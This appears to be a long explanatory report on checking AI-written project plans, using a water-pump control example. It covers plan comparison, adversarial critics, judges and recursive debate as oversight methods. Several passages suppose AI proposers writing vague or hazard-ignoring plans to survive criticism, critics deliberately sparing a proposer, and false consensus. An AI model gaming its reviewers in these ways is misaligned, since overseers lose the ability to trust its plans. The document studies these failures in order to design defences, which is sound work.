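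Hao and colleagues train a network to find structural faults in plans. They treat each plan as a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow for each dependency. To produce training examples, they damage correct plans by swapping in a wrong tool, deleting steps or merging several steps into one, while making sure the types still match. The network scores the whole plan and marks the steps and dependencies most likely to be wrong. A language model then repairs the plan in those places.

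Of the plans GPT-4o wrote for a set of machine-learning tasks, 34.2% matched the reference plan exactly. Repairs guided by the network raised this to 43.8%, while repairs guided by a type check alone raised it only to 34.8%. When GPT-4o reviewed its own plans without a diagnosis, the rate fell to 31.2%. The network's advantage was much smaller on another benchmark with more tools, where 42.8% of plans matched after repairs guided by the network and 42.4% after repairs guided by the type check.

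Such a network can give a sound plan a low score because the plan is unusual. Hao and colleagues counted a plan as correct only if it matched the one reference plan, so a good plan that did the job differently counted as wrong. The score also depends on how often particular tools followed one another in the training plans, so a sound but rare arrangement may be scored as risky. The network also needs thousands of reference plans, which nobody has for waterworks. The utility could use the scores to decide where a person should look first, but should not reject a plan because of a low score alone.

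Plan A can pass all of these tests if the list mentions only a lost signal and the model that rebuilds the plan interprets it generously. A plan can score high on coverage and still miss the stuck sensor, which is only one item among many but bursts the main. Passing therefore shows only that a plan is complete enough to be worth comparing with others.

### Why disagreement is weak evidence of error

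*Refereed delegation* is a method from computer science for settling disagreements between machines that nobody fully trusts. A client with a weak computer gives the same program to several powerful servers. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) showed in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* that the client can always find the right answer as long as one server is honest, whatever the program computes. They also built a working version for Windows programs.

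If the servers return the same result, the client accepts it. If they don't, the client looks for the step where they diverged, starting by asking both for a short fingerprint of the program's state halfway through. If the fingerprints match, the servers diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first. The client keeps halving the remaining section this way until it reaches a single step that both servers started in the same state but finished in different states. For a program of a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds. The client then runs that step itself to see which server was wrong.

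Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted the method to training and running neural networks. Their referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power that the model needs. Honest servers could still disagree, because different chips add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c). Arun and colleagues therefore wrote software that forces the same order on every chip, which requires around 60% more computing for a small language model. With that software, a difference between two servers' results proves that somebody made a mistake or cheated.

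Plans lack almost everything that makes this search work. Two proposers start from the same goal but follow different sequences of steps, so there is no halfway point at which to compare them. Even if someone found the first decision on which they differed, no rule would make one choice right. One might begin by listing the station's components and the other by listing its hazards, and both choices are reasonable. The utility can't remove such differences by telling every planner to work in the same order, because it uses several planners to get different approaches.

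Agreement among planners is also weaker evidence than agreement among servers in refereed delegation. There, the client can trust a unanimous result because it assumes that at least one server is honest, and an honest server running a fixed program gets the right answer. An honest planner can still overlook the stuck sensor. Arun and colleagues point out that their referee also accepts a wrong result if every server is dishonest.

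Experiments with language models give some support to the idea that good decompositions differ. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on several kinds of task using five styles of decomposition. The model did best on school maths (93.5%) when it reasoned through all the steps in a single reply, and best on programming problems (89.9%) when it chose each step after seeing the result of the last. On questions that combine facts from several documents, this second style did worst, scoring 53.3% compared with 60.3% for no decomposition. A network of subtasks drawn up in advance did best on those questions, with 65.2%.

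Which style does best can also depend on the test. On a different set of programming tasks, which another model graded, reasoning in a single reply came out ahead. The tasks were short, the model was small, and Liu and colleagues compared ways of solving a problem rather than rival plans for one project. Still, no style did best on every test, so the utility has little reason to treat an unfamiliar structure as a sign of a bad plan.

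### Two more plans for the pumps

Suppose two other proposers divide the water utility's project differently. Plan B has a subtask for each operating mode, and Plan C has one for each hazard.

| Plan | Subtask | What its specification requires |
|---|---|---|
| B | Start-up | Bring the pumps up from standstill until the reported pressure reaches 4 bar |
| B | Day running | Hold the reported pressure between 4 and 5 bar by switching pumps on and off |
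| B | Night running | Hold the reported pressure between 3 and 4 bar while demand is low |
| B | Shutdown | Stop all pumps within two seconds of a reported pressure above 6 bar |
| B | Mode selector | Keep exactly one mode active at any moment |
| C | Pressure too high | Halt all pumps within two seconds if either of two sensors reads above 6 bar |
| C | Pressure too low | Speed the pumps up while the accepted reading is below 4 bar, and slow them down while it is above 5 |
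| C | False reading | Reject the reading and hold the pumps at a fixed safe speed if the two sensors differ by more than 0.3 bar |
| C | Power failure | Restart the pumps one at a time when the power returns |
| C | Wasted electricity | Choose the cheapest pump speed that the other subtasks allow |

Plans A and B share the fault even though their only common subtask is the emergency stop, which Plan B calls "Shutdown". If the sensor sticks at 3.9 bar during the night, the software under Plan B does nothing unusual until day running begins. Then, because the reading is below 4 bar, it switches on one pump after another, and the main bursts in the morning instead.

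A numerical measure of the distance between plans would not help here. Researchers in automated planning use such measures to pick varied plans from a large set. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) defines the usual ones, which compare the actions in two plans, the links by which one action makes another possible, or the states that the plans pass through. In *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023), Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues tried five measures on two plans for moving crates that differed only in which truck they used. On a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the measures gave 1, 0.79, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.

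The score of 0.25 is the number of actions the plans share divided by the number that appear in either. Six actions don't involve a truck, so both plans contain them. Each plan also has nine actions that name its own truck, which gives 6 / (6 + 9 + 9) = 0.25. Two other plans, which delivered the crates in different orders, scored 1 because their actions were the same, though Abdelwahed and colleagues considered them meaningfully different. So the measure registers a large difference when the truck changes and none when the order changes. The utility might want the opposite, or might not care about either.

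### Sorting the differences

It is more useful to ask what kind of difference each one is, because that largely determines who has to deal with it.

| Kind of difference | Example | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | One plan has the AI write the forecaster before the pump controller, another the reverse | Check whether either subtask depends on the other |
| Grain | Plan A has one pump controller, and Plan B divides its work among three modes | Check whether the smaller specifications together imply the larger one |
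| Method | Plan A changes the speed of the pumps, and Plan B switches them on and off | Check the certificate for whichever method the plan uses |
| Scope | Plan C has a subtask for false readings, and Plan A has none | Ask a judge whether the project needs it |
| Assumptions | Plan A relies on the reported pressure being the real one, and Plan C does not | Ask a judge whether the assumption is safe |

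Differences in order, grain and method affect how the plans produce a result that both are meant to produce. The certificates and the tests of the joins already cover that, so a program can settle most of these differences. Differences in scope and assumptions affect what a plan is meant to produce and under what conditions. These are part of the unverified residue, so they usually need a judge.

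The division has exceptions. For example, switching pumps on and off may wear them out sooner, even though both methods meet their specifications. Whether the utility cares about wear is then a question of scope, because no plan mentions it. A steering planner could also pass off a missing precaution as a difference in grain by saying that the pump controller already includes it. The checker should ask for the exact sentence in the specification that requires the precaution, and treat the difference as one of scope if there is no such sentence.

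Plan C can expose the fault in Plan A when the checker matches each subtask in Plan C to the part of Plan A that does the same work. "Pressure too high" corresponds to the emergency stop, and "pressure too low" to the pump controller. For "false reading", it is better to compare what each part does in a specific case, since a checker who matches by topic might pick Plan A's sensor reader. Suppose a sensor sticks at 3.9 bar while the pressure rises. Plan C's subtask detects that the two sensors disagree and stops speeding up the pumps, but Plan A's sensor reader passes on the false 3.9, so the two do different work.

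Plan A therefore has no counterpart. The judge can now ask whether the plan needs one, which is a precise question that an engineer can answer quickly. Nobody had to suspect Plan A beforehand or understand how its proposer arrived at it. Plan B needs the same check because it also acts on a single reported pressure.

Comparing Plan A with Plan C exposed the worst fault in Plan A, but that doesn't make Plan C the better plan. Plan C also has to be checked against Plan A. It lacks Plan A's operator display, so nobody at the station would learn that the software had rejected a reading. The station might then run for weeks on the fixed speed, with too little pressure at busy times.

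### What comparison costs

Comparing every plan with every other quickly becomes a lot of work. Five plans form 10 pairs, and nine form 36. Comparing five plans with one common list takes only five comparisons, and most of that work has already been done in the screening for coverage.

The size of each comparison matters too. Suppose there are *k* plans with *n* subtasks each, and a list with *L* items. Matching every subtask with every subtask in every other plan takes n² × k(k − 1)/2 small checks, and matching every subtask with every item takes k × n × L. The list is cheaper if

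L < n(k − 1)/2.

For five plans with five subtasks each, checking the plans against a list takes less work than comparing them directly only if the list has fewer than 10 items, so a thorough list could take more work for a project as small as the pump example. With 200 subtasks per plan, the list takes less work up to 400 items.

The drawback is that the checker can only find what somebody put on the list. If the list mentions a lost signal but not a false reading, Plan A and Plan C get the same mark for sensors. The checker should therefore also collect every subtask and assumption in each plan that matches no item. Plan C's "false reading" matches none, so it becomes a new item, and the checker tests the other four plans against it. This adds the pooled concerns to the list and requires four more checks for each one.

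Even then, the list will omit any hazard that wasn't on it to begin with and that no plan mentions. If it treats hazards one at a time, it can also miss combinations, such as a power failure that resets one sensor and not the other. So the utility may still want to compare a few pairs of plans directly, starting with those that rely on different assumptions.

Some comparisons are hard even for a computer. In *hierarchical planning*, a program breaks tasks into smaller ones until only single actions remain. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) studies how hard it is to verify such a plan, which means deciding whether a given sequence of actions carries out a given set of tasks. The utility would face this problem if it wanted to know whether a schedule from Plan B also carries out everything in Plan A.

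The problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Brand and colleagues proved that this holds even if the tasks form separate chains, there are only two kinds of action, and no action affects any other. In that case, the problem is to decide whether several words in the letters *a* and *b* can be interleaved to spell a given longer word, keeping the letters of each word in order. Each *a* in the long word could come from any of the short ones, so the number of possibilities grows very fast. The problem is easy if all the tasks form a single chain, and manageable if there are only a few chains.

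A proposer can remove most of the difficulty by writing down which task each action belongs to. The checker then only has to go through the sequence once to confirm that the assignment is complete and in the right order. This assignment is a certificate, and the form could include a field for it wherever a plan has a schedule. It shows only that the actions match the tasks, not that the tasks are enough to keep the pressure safe.

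### The risks of merging plans

Once the utility knows that Plan A lacks a check for false readings and Plan C has one, it may want to copy that subtask into Plan A. But the combined plan would contain connections between subtasks that neither proposer examined, and in this case one of them is dangerous.

Plan C's check rejects false readings, but Plan A's emergency stop is designed to receive a value at most one second old. If the merged software passes on nothing when it rejects a reading, the emergency stop has no value to act on and fails when the sensor does. If the software passes on the false value, the pump controller receives 3.9 bar and orders more speed while the new check orders a fixed speed, and the plan doesn't specify which command takes priority. Neither problem existed in Plan C, where every subtask used only accepted readings and the emergency stop monitored both sensors.

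The number of such joins grows as the utility merges more. Adding one subtask to a plan with five creates five new pairs of subtasks that might affect each other. Combining two plans of five creates 45 pairs. The original proposers could have considered the 10 pairs within each plan, which leaves 25 that nobody has considered. In many of these pairs, the subtasks won't affect each other, but somebody has to establish which.

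Xu and colleagues found that language models are not yet reliable at making parts fit together. Afoud and Wu warn that a plan that connects subtasks wrongly cannot be repaired later, because every following step builds on the error. In their pilot, which used only a handful of questions, adding a planning stage without a check on the connections made a small model perform worse.

Sending the concern back to Plan A's proposer for revision is usually safer. That proposer can identify which parts of the plan use the reported pressure and change them together, perhaps by having the emergency stop read a second sensor directly. If the utility does merge plans, it should treat the result as a new plan. Someone has to write a new argument that its subtasks suffice, and the merged plan has to pass every screening test, including those that both source plans passed.

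## Having adversarial models criticise the plans

Comparing the plans exposed the stuck sensor only because one of them accounted for false readings. If all of them had relied on the reported pressure, they would not have differed on that point. A critic can find the fault without a better plan to compare with, by looking for a situation in which the software meets every specification and the project still fails.

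Plan A's proposer claims that the five specifications are enough in every situation the pumps could face, but nobody can check every situation. To refute the claim, the critic needs to find only one in which the specifications are not enough. Like the pooled concerns, such a situation is usually easier to check than to find, so a complete description of it serves as a certificate that the plan has a flaw. A critic can't certify that the plan has no flaws, because failing to find one doesn't show that there are none.

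### What counts as an objection

A judge can check three kinds of objection against the text of a plan:

- a named hazard: Plan A has no answer to a pressure sensor that sticks at 3.9 bar;
- a missing subtask: the utility asked for the lowest electricity cost, but none of Plan A's specifications mentions cost;
- a counterexample at a join: Plan C halts the pumps if either sensor reads above 6 bar and holds them at a fixed speed if the sensors differ by more than 0.3 bar, so if one reads 6.2 and the other 5.0, the pumps receive two commands that they cannot both obey.

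Each objection should give the starting situation, quote the sentences of the plan that apply, and follow events to the point where the project misses its goal. The objection "The plan relies too much on its sensor" does none of this, even though it is true. Once an objection does all three, the proposer has to quote a sentence of the plan that deals with the situation or show that the situation can't arise.

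An experiment with code reviews suggests that rules of this kind matter a good deal. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), one model reviewed a proposed change to a program and a second model, the critic, attacked the review. The two exchanged messages until they agreed. Qiu and Gill tested this on 100 real code changes and compared the results with human reviewers' comments. They measured the match with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most of the system's comments match a human's and the system finds most of the human comments.

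At first the reviewer and critic together scored 0.457, less than a reviewer working alone (0.495). Qiu and Gill then changed only the instructions. A critic that disagreed now had to either cite code that contradicted the review or mark its point as an unproven concern. If it marked a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that settled the matter. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods they tried.

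The gain may be smaller on new material, because the researchers tested the new instructions on the same 100 changes they had used to find faults in the old ones. The scoring also counts a sound comment as an error if no human made it.

Requiring the critic to quote the plan works better for errors than for omissions. Plan A never mentions stuck sensors, so the critic has no false sentence about them to quote. It has to quote the sentences that apply when a sensor sticks and show what they lead to.

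### Three ways to arrange the criticism

The utility can appoint a critic for each plan, let the proposers attack one another's plans, or have two sides argue before a judge.

| Arrangement | What each side gains from | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| A critic attacks one plan | The critic gains from each distinct fault that the judge upholds, and the proposer from a plan that survives | The critic must trace a failure, and the proposer must then show where the plan prevents it |
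| Proposers attack each other's plans | Each proposer gains from upheld objections to rival plans and from the survival of its own | Each must trace failures in the rival plans and answer those traced in its own |
| Two sides debate before a judge | Each side gains if the judge decides for it | One side must support the claim that the subtasks suffice, and the other must refute it |

With a separate critic, the utility can decide how speculative the objections may be. Suppose the critic gains 1 point for an objection that the judge upholds and loses *c* points for one that the judge rejects. If it expects the judge to uphold an objection with probability *p*, raising it pays when

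p − (1 − p)c > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 1, the critic objects only if it estimates that the objection is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 0.25, it objects if the estimated chance of being right is above one in five. For hazards that could burst a main, the utility may want to hear objections with even a one-in-twenty chance of being right, which requires a penalty of about 0.05. The scheme works only if the judge rules correctly and the critic can estimate its chances. It should also award points only once per distinct fault, since otherwise the critic can split one fault into five objections.

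Proposers know the project well, so they make useful critics. The proposer of Plan C has already worked out how to handle false readings and will notice at once that Plan A doesn't handle them. But proposers have no reason to mention a fault that their own plan shares. Plans A and B both rely on a single reported pressure, so neither proposer can criticise the other on that point without damaging its own plan. If the utility had received only those two plans, it would need an outside critic to point out that the sensor could be wrong.

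Research on language models often uses "debate" for something milder. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then adopt the most frequent answer. Doing this with plans would make the proposals more alike and remove the differences that the utility collected them for. Proposers should therefore exchange objections but not rewrite their plans to agree.

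Li and colleagues describe an adversarial debate in which one model defends a solution, another opposes it with its own solution, and a judge reads the whole exchange before deciding. When the debate is about plans, the opponent can either attack the first plan or defend a rival one.

Management researchers have studied the same choice. Appointing someone to attack a plan is known as *devil's advocacy*. In 1969 Richard Mason proposed *dialectical inquiry* as an alternative, in which planners set the plan against a counterplan built on opposite assumptions. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both methods with ordinary consensus in a 1986 laboratory experiment. Both led to better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep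 working together. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found no general advantage for dialectical inquiry over devil's advocacy.

These experiments studied people, and models may respond differently. Still, the 1986 result fits the utility's problem, because Plan A fails through an assumption that its proposer never stated. A debate between Plans A and C would expose that assumption. The utility already has several plans, so it doesn't need to produce a separate counterplan. If all the plans make the same assumption, though, none can serve as a counterplan on that point, and a devil's advocate is the better choice.

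### An exchange about the sensor

Suppose a critic receives Plan A and the utility's goal. In its objection, it starts with the pressure at 4.5 bar and the sensor stuck at 3.9, quotes the pump controller's rule for readings below 4 bar, and traces what the pumps do until the main bursts.

The proposer replies that the emergency stop prevents this. The critic quotes the specification, under which the stop reacts to a *reported* pressure above 6 bar. The reported pressure is still 3.9 bar. The proposer then argues that an operator would notice the fault on the display, but the display also shows 3.9 bar, a normal value.

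The proposer could now claim that the sensor never sticks. That would answer the objection if it were true, but the claim has to go on the plan's list of assumptions, and the proposer has to support it. The judge asks for the maintenance records, finds two stuck sensors in the past five years and upholds the objection. The judge did not have to understand how the pump controller works or decide whether Plan A is good overall.

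Not every plausible question should change the plan. If the critic had asked what happens when an operator wants to set the pressure limits by hand, the judge could have pointed out that the goal doesn't require manual limits. The critic would have lost points, and the plan would have stayed the same.

Plan A's proposer can now revise its plan, for example by adding a second sensor and a rule for disagreements between the two. The revised plan has to pass the screening tests again and go back to a critic, because the new sensor adds new joins. In *Adversarial Review*, nobody edits the document until the reviewer and the critic have settled on one review. The planner then makes its changes, and every new version starts a new round. This keeps both sides arguing about the same text and stops the planner from acting on an objection that the critic is about to refute.

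### What critics have added to plans

Most experiments with critics concern finished answers or code, but a few concern plans. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) placed a verifier between the model that wrote a plan and the model that carried it out. The verifier checked whether the plan covered every part of the request, whether each step specified a tool and its inputs, and whether earlier steps would produce what later steps needed. If it found a specific defect, the planner revised the plan, at most twice. The tasks came from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which models use software tools to answer varied requests.

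The same model, MiniMax-M2.7, carried out all the plans in the main comparison. The table gives the share of tasks completed successfully.

| Planner | No verifier | GLM-5.1 as verifier | GPT-5.4 as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

The best team combined the weaker planner with the stronger verifier. It cost 3.9 cents per task, slightly less than the 4.2 cents for GPT-5.4 planning without a verifier, because checking a short plan takes less output than writing one. Letting GPT-5.4 check its own plans raised the cost to 7 cents without improving the results. The weaker verifier lowered the stronger planner's score by 5.1 points, presumably because its criticism led the planner to change sound plans.

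Accuracy figures in this study have a margin of error of two to three points either way. The 13.9-point gain from giving GLM-5.1 a stronger verifier is well outside that range, but the 3.4-point lead over GPT-5.4 planning alone could be partly chance. On a second benchmark, with questions about companies' financial documents, a verifier raised accuracy from 53.3% to 62.7%.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding a verifier is worthwhile only if it could have planned better than the planner. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to check strong planners with weaker models. It is also unclear how much the verifier contributed as a critic, because a stronger model that explains what is wrong with a plan may in effect be supplying a better one.

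Jiang and colleagues told the verifier to approve any plan that seemed workable unless it found a specific defect. They chose this rule because, in earlier research, models asked to correct themselves reported too many false problems. They did not compare the rule with a stricter instruction, so nobody can tell how much of the gain depends on it.

The rule could easily let Plan A through. The plan's parts are concrete, they pass data to one another in the right order, and the verifier has instructions not to object when exhaustive checks are missing. Approval by default makes sense when a failed task costs a few cents and the planner acts on every objection without further review, because each false objection can spoil a good plan. A burst main costs far more, and in the utility's procedure a judge rules on each objection before the proposer changes anything. A false objection there mostly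 wastes the judge's time, so the critic can raise more doubts.

*Adversarial Review* tested criticism of a written plan before any code was written. The task was to fix 500 real faults reported in open-source software. The main model first wrote a document that set out the cause of the fault, the proposed repair, the alternatives it had rejected, the risks and the files it would change. A reviewer and a critic examined this document before the main model wrote the code, and then they examined the code.

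This method fixed 75.2% of the faults. The same model without any review fixed 71.6%, and a method with three independent reviewers and a fourth model that combined their reviews fixed 72.6%. The full method fixed 18 more of the 500 faults than the model without review, but used about four and a half times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. Qiu and Gill give no margin of error and did not test plan review without code review, so the extra repairs could have come from either stage or partly from chance.

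In one case, resetting a chart in a plotting library wiped out settings that hid some of its labels. The other two methods added code to restore the settings afterwards, and both repairs failed the hidden tests. The reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic objected, and the main model instead removed the step that wiped out the settings. Its repair was less than half as long as either of the others and was the only one to pass.

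An experiment with plans for managing mobile networks found a much larger gain, but the result is harder to interpret. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Debate-Based Large Language Model (LLM) for Complex Task Planning*, asked GPT-4o to split each of 110 tasks into steps. GPT-4o-mini then added or refined steps before the two models worked out the steps one at a time. The paper's score, coverage, is the average share of expected technical terms that appear in the answer.

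| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 39.6% |
| Both, without splitting the task | 49.8% |
| Both, splitting the task, one round | 81.2% |
| Both, splitting the task, two rounds | 72.8% |
| Both, splitting the task, three rounds | 68.5% |

The second model was asked to add to the first model's list. It was not rewarded for finding faults, and no judge decided whether its additions belonged there. Splitting the task also let the models write far more. In the published example, one round produced 13 steps, which means 28 model calls (two for the list and two for each step), compared with two without splitting. An answer that long will contain more of the expected terms with or without debate. Lin and colleagues did not test one model splitting the task by itself, so the effect of the second model is unknown.

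The decline after the first round is more informative, because wrong or useless additions do not lower this score. The longer exchanges must therefore have left out expected terms that the shorter ones included. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overwriting and excessive splitting, since the number of steps rose to between 20 and 30 per task (from 13 to 23 in their example). A proposer that splits the pump controller into ten subtasks to satisfy a critic may likewise end up with a worse plan than it started with and many more joins to check.

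### Whether debate beats a vote

Debate among models takes more computation than a vote on their independent answers, because every model has to read and respond to the others. The extra computation is worthwhile only if debate finds errors that the vote would miss.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested this on logic puzzles with known solutions. In each puzzle, some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some do either, and the solver has to work out each character's type from what they say. Three models first answered independently. They then discussed the characters one at a time, revised their answers and voted again on each character. If the final vote produced no majority, another model, GPT-5, decided.

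| Characters in the puzzle | Solved by vote before debate | Solved by vote after debate | Average model before debate | Average model after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 69% | 35% | 77% |
| 6 | 6% | 47% | 27% | 56% |
| 8 | 3% | 36% | 23% | 45% |

The gains are large, but the vote was an unusually weak baseline. Before the debate, voting solved fewer puzzles than the average model did alone, since two weak models could outvote a strong one. The discussion also gave each model many more chances to reason about every character. Some of the gain might have appeared if the models had reviewed their answers without seeing anyone else's, or if the same computation had been used to generate more independent answers. The models' individual accuracy also rose, so GPT-5's tie-breaking can't explain the whole improvement.

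The make-up of the team mattered more than the rules of the debate. Teams of strong models did best, and mixing different strong models helped a little more. A team of three weak models did poorly however the debate was organised. Adding a second pass through the puzzle, changing the order of discussion and showing confidence scores made no clear difference.

When the models initially had no clear majority on a puzzle, their final answers were somewhat better, after controlling for other factors. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that early disagreement is productive. The finding supports keeping proposals separate until criticism begins, although the correlation could have other causes.

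*Adversarial Review* offers a second comparison, on 105 programming problems. A model working alone solved 77%, and with two independent reviewers it solved 75%. It solved 82% with three independent reviewers and a model that combined their reviews, and 87% with one reviewer and one critic that argued with each other. The last two results differ by about five problems. The arguing pair could also send the program back for revision more often than the independent reviewers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of arguing.

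Other research gives little reason to expect a general answer. Li and colleagues compared several arrangements and found that more elaborate ones did not consistently improve reasoning, though they used only a small model with 7 billion parameters. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of debate among models. Most used a similar design, in which every model reads everything the others write and a vote decides the outcome. According to the review, researchers settled on this design by convention rather than by comparing it with alternatives. Each debate also involves about a dozen interacting design choices, so results from different studies are hard to compare unless researchers report every choice.

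None of these tests closely matches the utility's situation. A vote can solve a logic puzzle if enough models find the one right answer, but with plans, several may be acceptable and all may share a fault. The utility needs to know whether critics find faults that pooling the proposers' concerns would miss. An experiment could measure this by giving both methods the same budget and the same old projects with known flaws.

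### When the judge knows less than the models

A judge will often understand a plan less well than the models that argue about it. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly with the debate and 48% without it, while human judges answered 88% correctly with it and 60% without.

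The judge in that experiment lacked information but could reason well enough to use what the debaters supplied. A judge that lacks skill is in a worse position. In the tool-use experiment of Jiang and colleagues, the weaker verifier could see the whole plan and still did harm. Wu and colleagues suggest that weak models cannot tell good arguments from bad ones. They observed that teammates corrected their mistakes less often after good arguments from a strong model (80%) than after those from a weaker one (93%). But the strong model's teammates may have been weaker, which would produce the same pattern.

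The difference between the two kinds of ignorance matters when the utility decides what to send to the judge. An engineer who has never seen the control software can still follow an argument about a stuck sensor through five quoted sentences, but may have no way to assess a claim that two control loops will start to oscillate under certain loads. The critic should then support the claim with something the engineer can run, such as a simulation that produces the oscillation. If neither side can supply such evidence, the judge should record the question as open instead of deciding which side sounded more competent.

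### How criticism goes wrong

Invented objections are the most common problem to expect, even from a fairly good critic. Let *q* be the share of subtasks with a serious gap, *s* the chance that the critic objects to such a subtask, and *f* the chance that it objects to a sound one. The share of its objections that are valid is

sq / (sq + f(1 − q)).

If 5% of subtasks have a serious gap and the critic finds 80% of the gaps but also objects to 10% of the sound subtasks, only about 30% of its objections are valid, so the judge has to dismiss more than two false objections for every valid one. A more careful planner leaves fewer gaps, which lowers the share of valid objections further.

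A critic does not always remove another model's weak objections. In one code review that Qiu and Gill examined, the reviewer reported one real fault and several vague worries. The critic agreed with all of these comments and added a speculative one of its own. The scoring model classed three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

Speculation can also make the work worse. For one repair, the main model only had to add an option to a function that writes tables. During planning, the reviewer asked what would happen if someone used the matching function for reading tables, and the critic did not object that this was outside the task. The main model changed the reading function as well, and the repair failed its tests. Without review, the model had made a smaller change that passed.

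Conformity has the opposite effect, because it removes sound objections. In another code review, the critic found a real fault that the reviewer had missed. The reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, the critic conceded, and the final review left the fault out. Qiu and Gill call this *false consensus*. Anyone who saw only the outcome would have thought that two models had independently approved the change.

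The pressure to agree was strong in the logic puzzles, where a model that was part of a wrong majority ended the round with the right answer in 34.4% of cases at best, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in only 3.6% for a smaller model of the same family. Yet these reversals contributed more to the final accuracy than any other change of position. A lone critic that objects to something all the proposers have accepted is in the position where models are most likely to give way, but also where its objection could be most valuable.

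The utility can watch for this by recording why each objection ended. A critic may withdraw an objection after the proposer has quoted a sentence that answers it. If the critic withdraws it without new evidence, the objection should still go to the judge. Critics also should not see how many others have approved the plan.

Persuasion without substance is harder to detect from the record, because a fluent answer can look correct to the judge. One test is to give a second judge only the quoted sentences and the sequence of events, without the arguments. If the two judges disagree, the first may have responded to how a side argued, or to a style like its own. The test can't help if the case depends on an explanation that quotations can't replace.

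Proposers may also learn to write plans that are hard to attack instead of good. A specification such as "the controller keeps the pressure safe under all foreseeable conditions" is too vague for the critic to contradict. A proposer could also assume away every awkward hazard, or leave out a useful subtask because each subtask gives the critic more to attack. The experiments described here gave models instructions but did not train proposers to survive criticism, so they don't show how often this would happen.

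The best protection against vague specifications is to let critics object to vagueness. The critic describes a case, such as a sensor that reads 3.9 bar when the true pressure is 5.5, and asks what the specification requires the pumps to do. If the proposer can't derive an answer from the text, the objection stands. Requiring certificates also helps, because nobody can prove that code keeps the pressure "safe" until someone has defined the word. If a proposer escapes criticism by assuming hazards away, its plan will stand out in the screening for coverage.

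A plan may also survive because the critic was too weak to find its flaw, deliberately spared the proposer, or faced a flaw that neither side could locate. The utility can test how weak its critics are by giving them a mix of plans that engineers believe to be sound and plans from which it has deliberately removed a precaution. The share of removed precautions that a critic notices estimates *s*, and its objections to the sound plans estimate *f*. Some of the removed precautions should be as inconspicuous as the missing check on a sensor that reports a normal value, because a critic that notices only a missing emergency stop would have approved Plan A.

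## Debating a decomposition when nobody can point to the flaw

The engineer could rule on the stuck sensor because the critic named the fault and traced its effects. Some flaws are much harder to identify. Plan A's emergency stop halts all the pumps within two seconds, and stopping a large flow so quickly can send a pressure surge through the mains. Whether the surge does damage depends on which valves are open, and a network with 40 valves has about 1.1 trillion combinations of open and closed valves.

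Suppose the proposer claims that no combination is dangerous. The critic, a model trained on data from hundreds of pipe networks, is confident that a network with this layout has at least one dangerous combination. But it can't identify the combination or explain its confidence in a way the engineer could check. Researchers have designed several forms of debate for claims like this, which are too large to check in full.

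### Recursive debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave more true and useful information, and one model's gain is the other's loss. The proposal assumes that telling a lie is harder than refuting one.

In *recursive debate*, one side supports its claim by splitting it into subclaims, and the other picks one to contest. The first side then splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. Counting primes, an example from Irving and colleagues, illustrates this on a small scale. There are 168 primes below 1,000. A debater who claims there are 169 has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of the two figures must be false. The opponent contests a half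 with a false figure, the debater divides it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add a few figures and check whether that number is prime.

With perfect debaters, debate lets a weak judge settle very hard questions. A judge who can only check a finished answer can handle problems in NP. If an opponent may reply once, the judge can settle whether some answer survives every possible objection. When the number of exchanges can grow with the size of the question, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves.

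Irving and colleagues also tried a simple debate about images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could see the whole image, so the experiment did not test what happens when the debaters can't find the truth either.

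Suppose a proposer claims that no combination of open and closed settings for 40 valves is dangerous. It can split this claim into the cases where the first valve is open and those where it is closed, and the critic chooses which to challenge. They repeat this for each valve until, after 40 rounds, one combination remains, which an engineer can simulate. A critic that knows the dangerous combination will win, but one that knows only that such a combination exists has to guess in every round. If there is just one, its chance of reaching it is one in 1.1 trillion.

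### Obfuscated arguments

An *obfuscated argument* is known to contain an error, but neither debater can feasibly locate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with factoring. If *x* is the product of two very large primes, a quick test shows that *x* is composite but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

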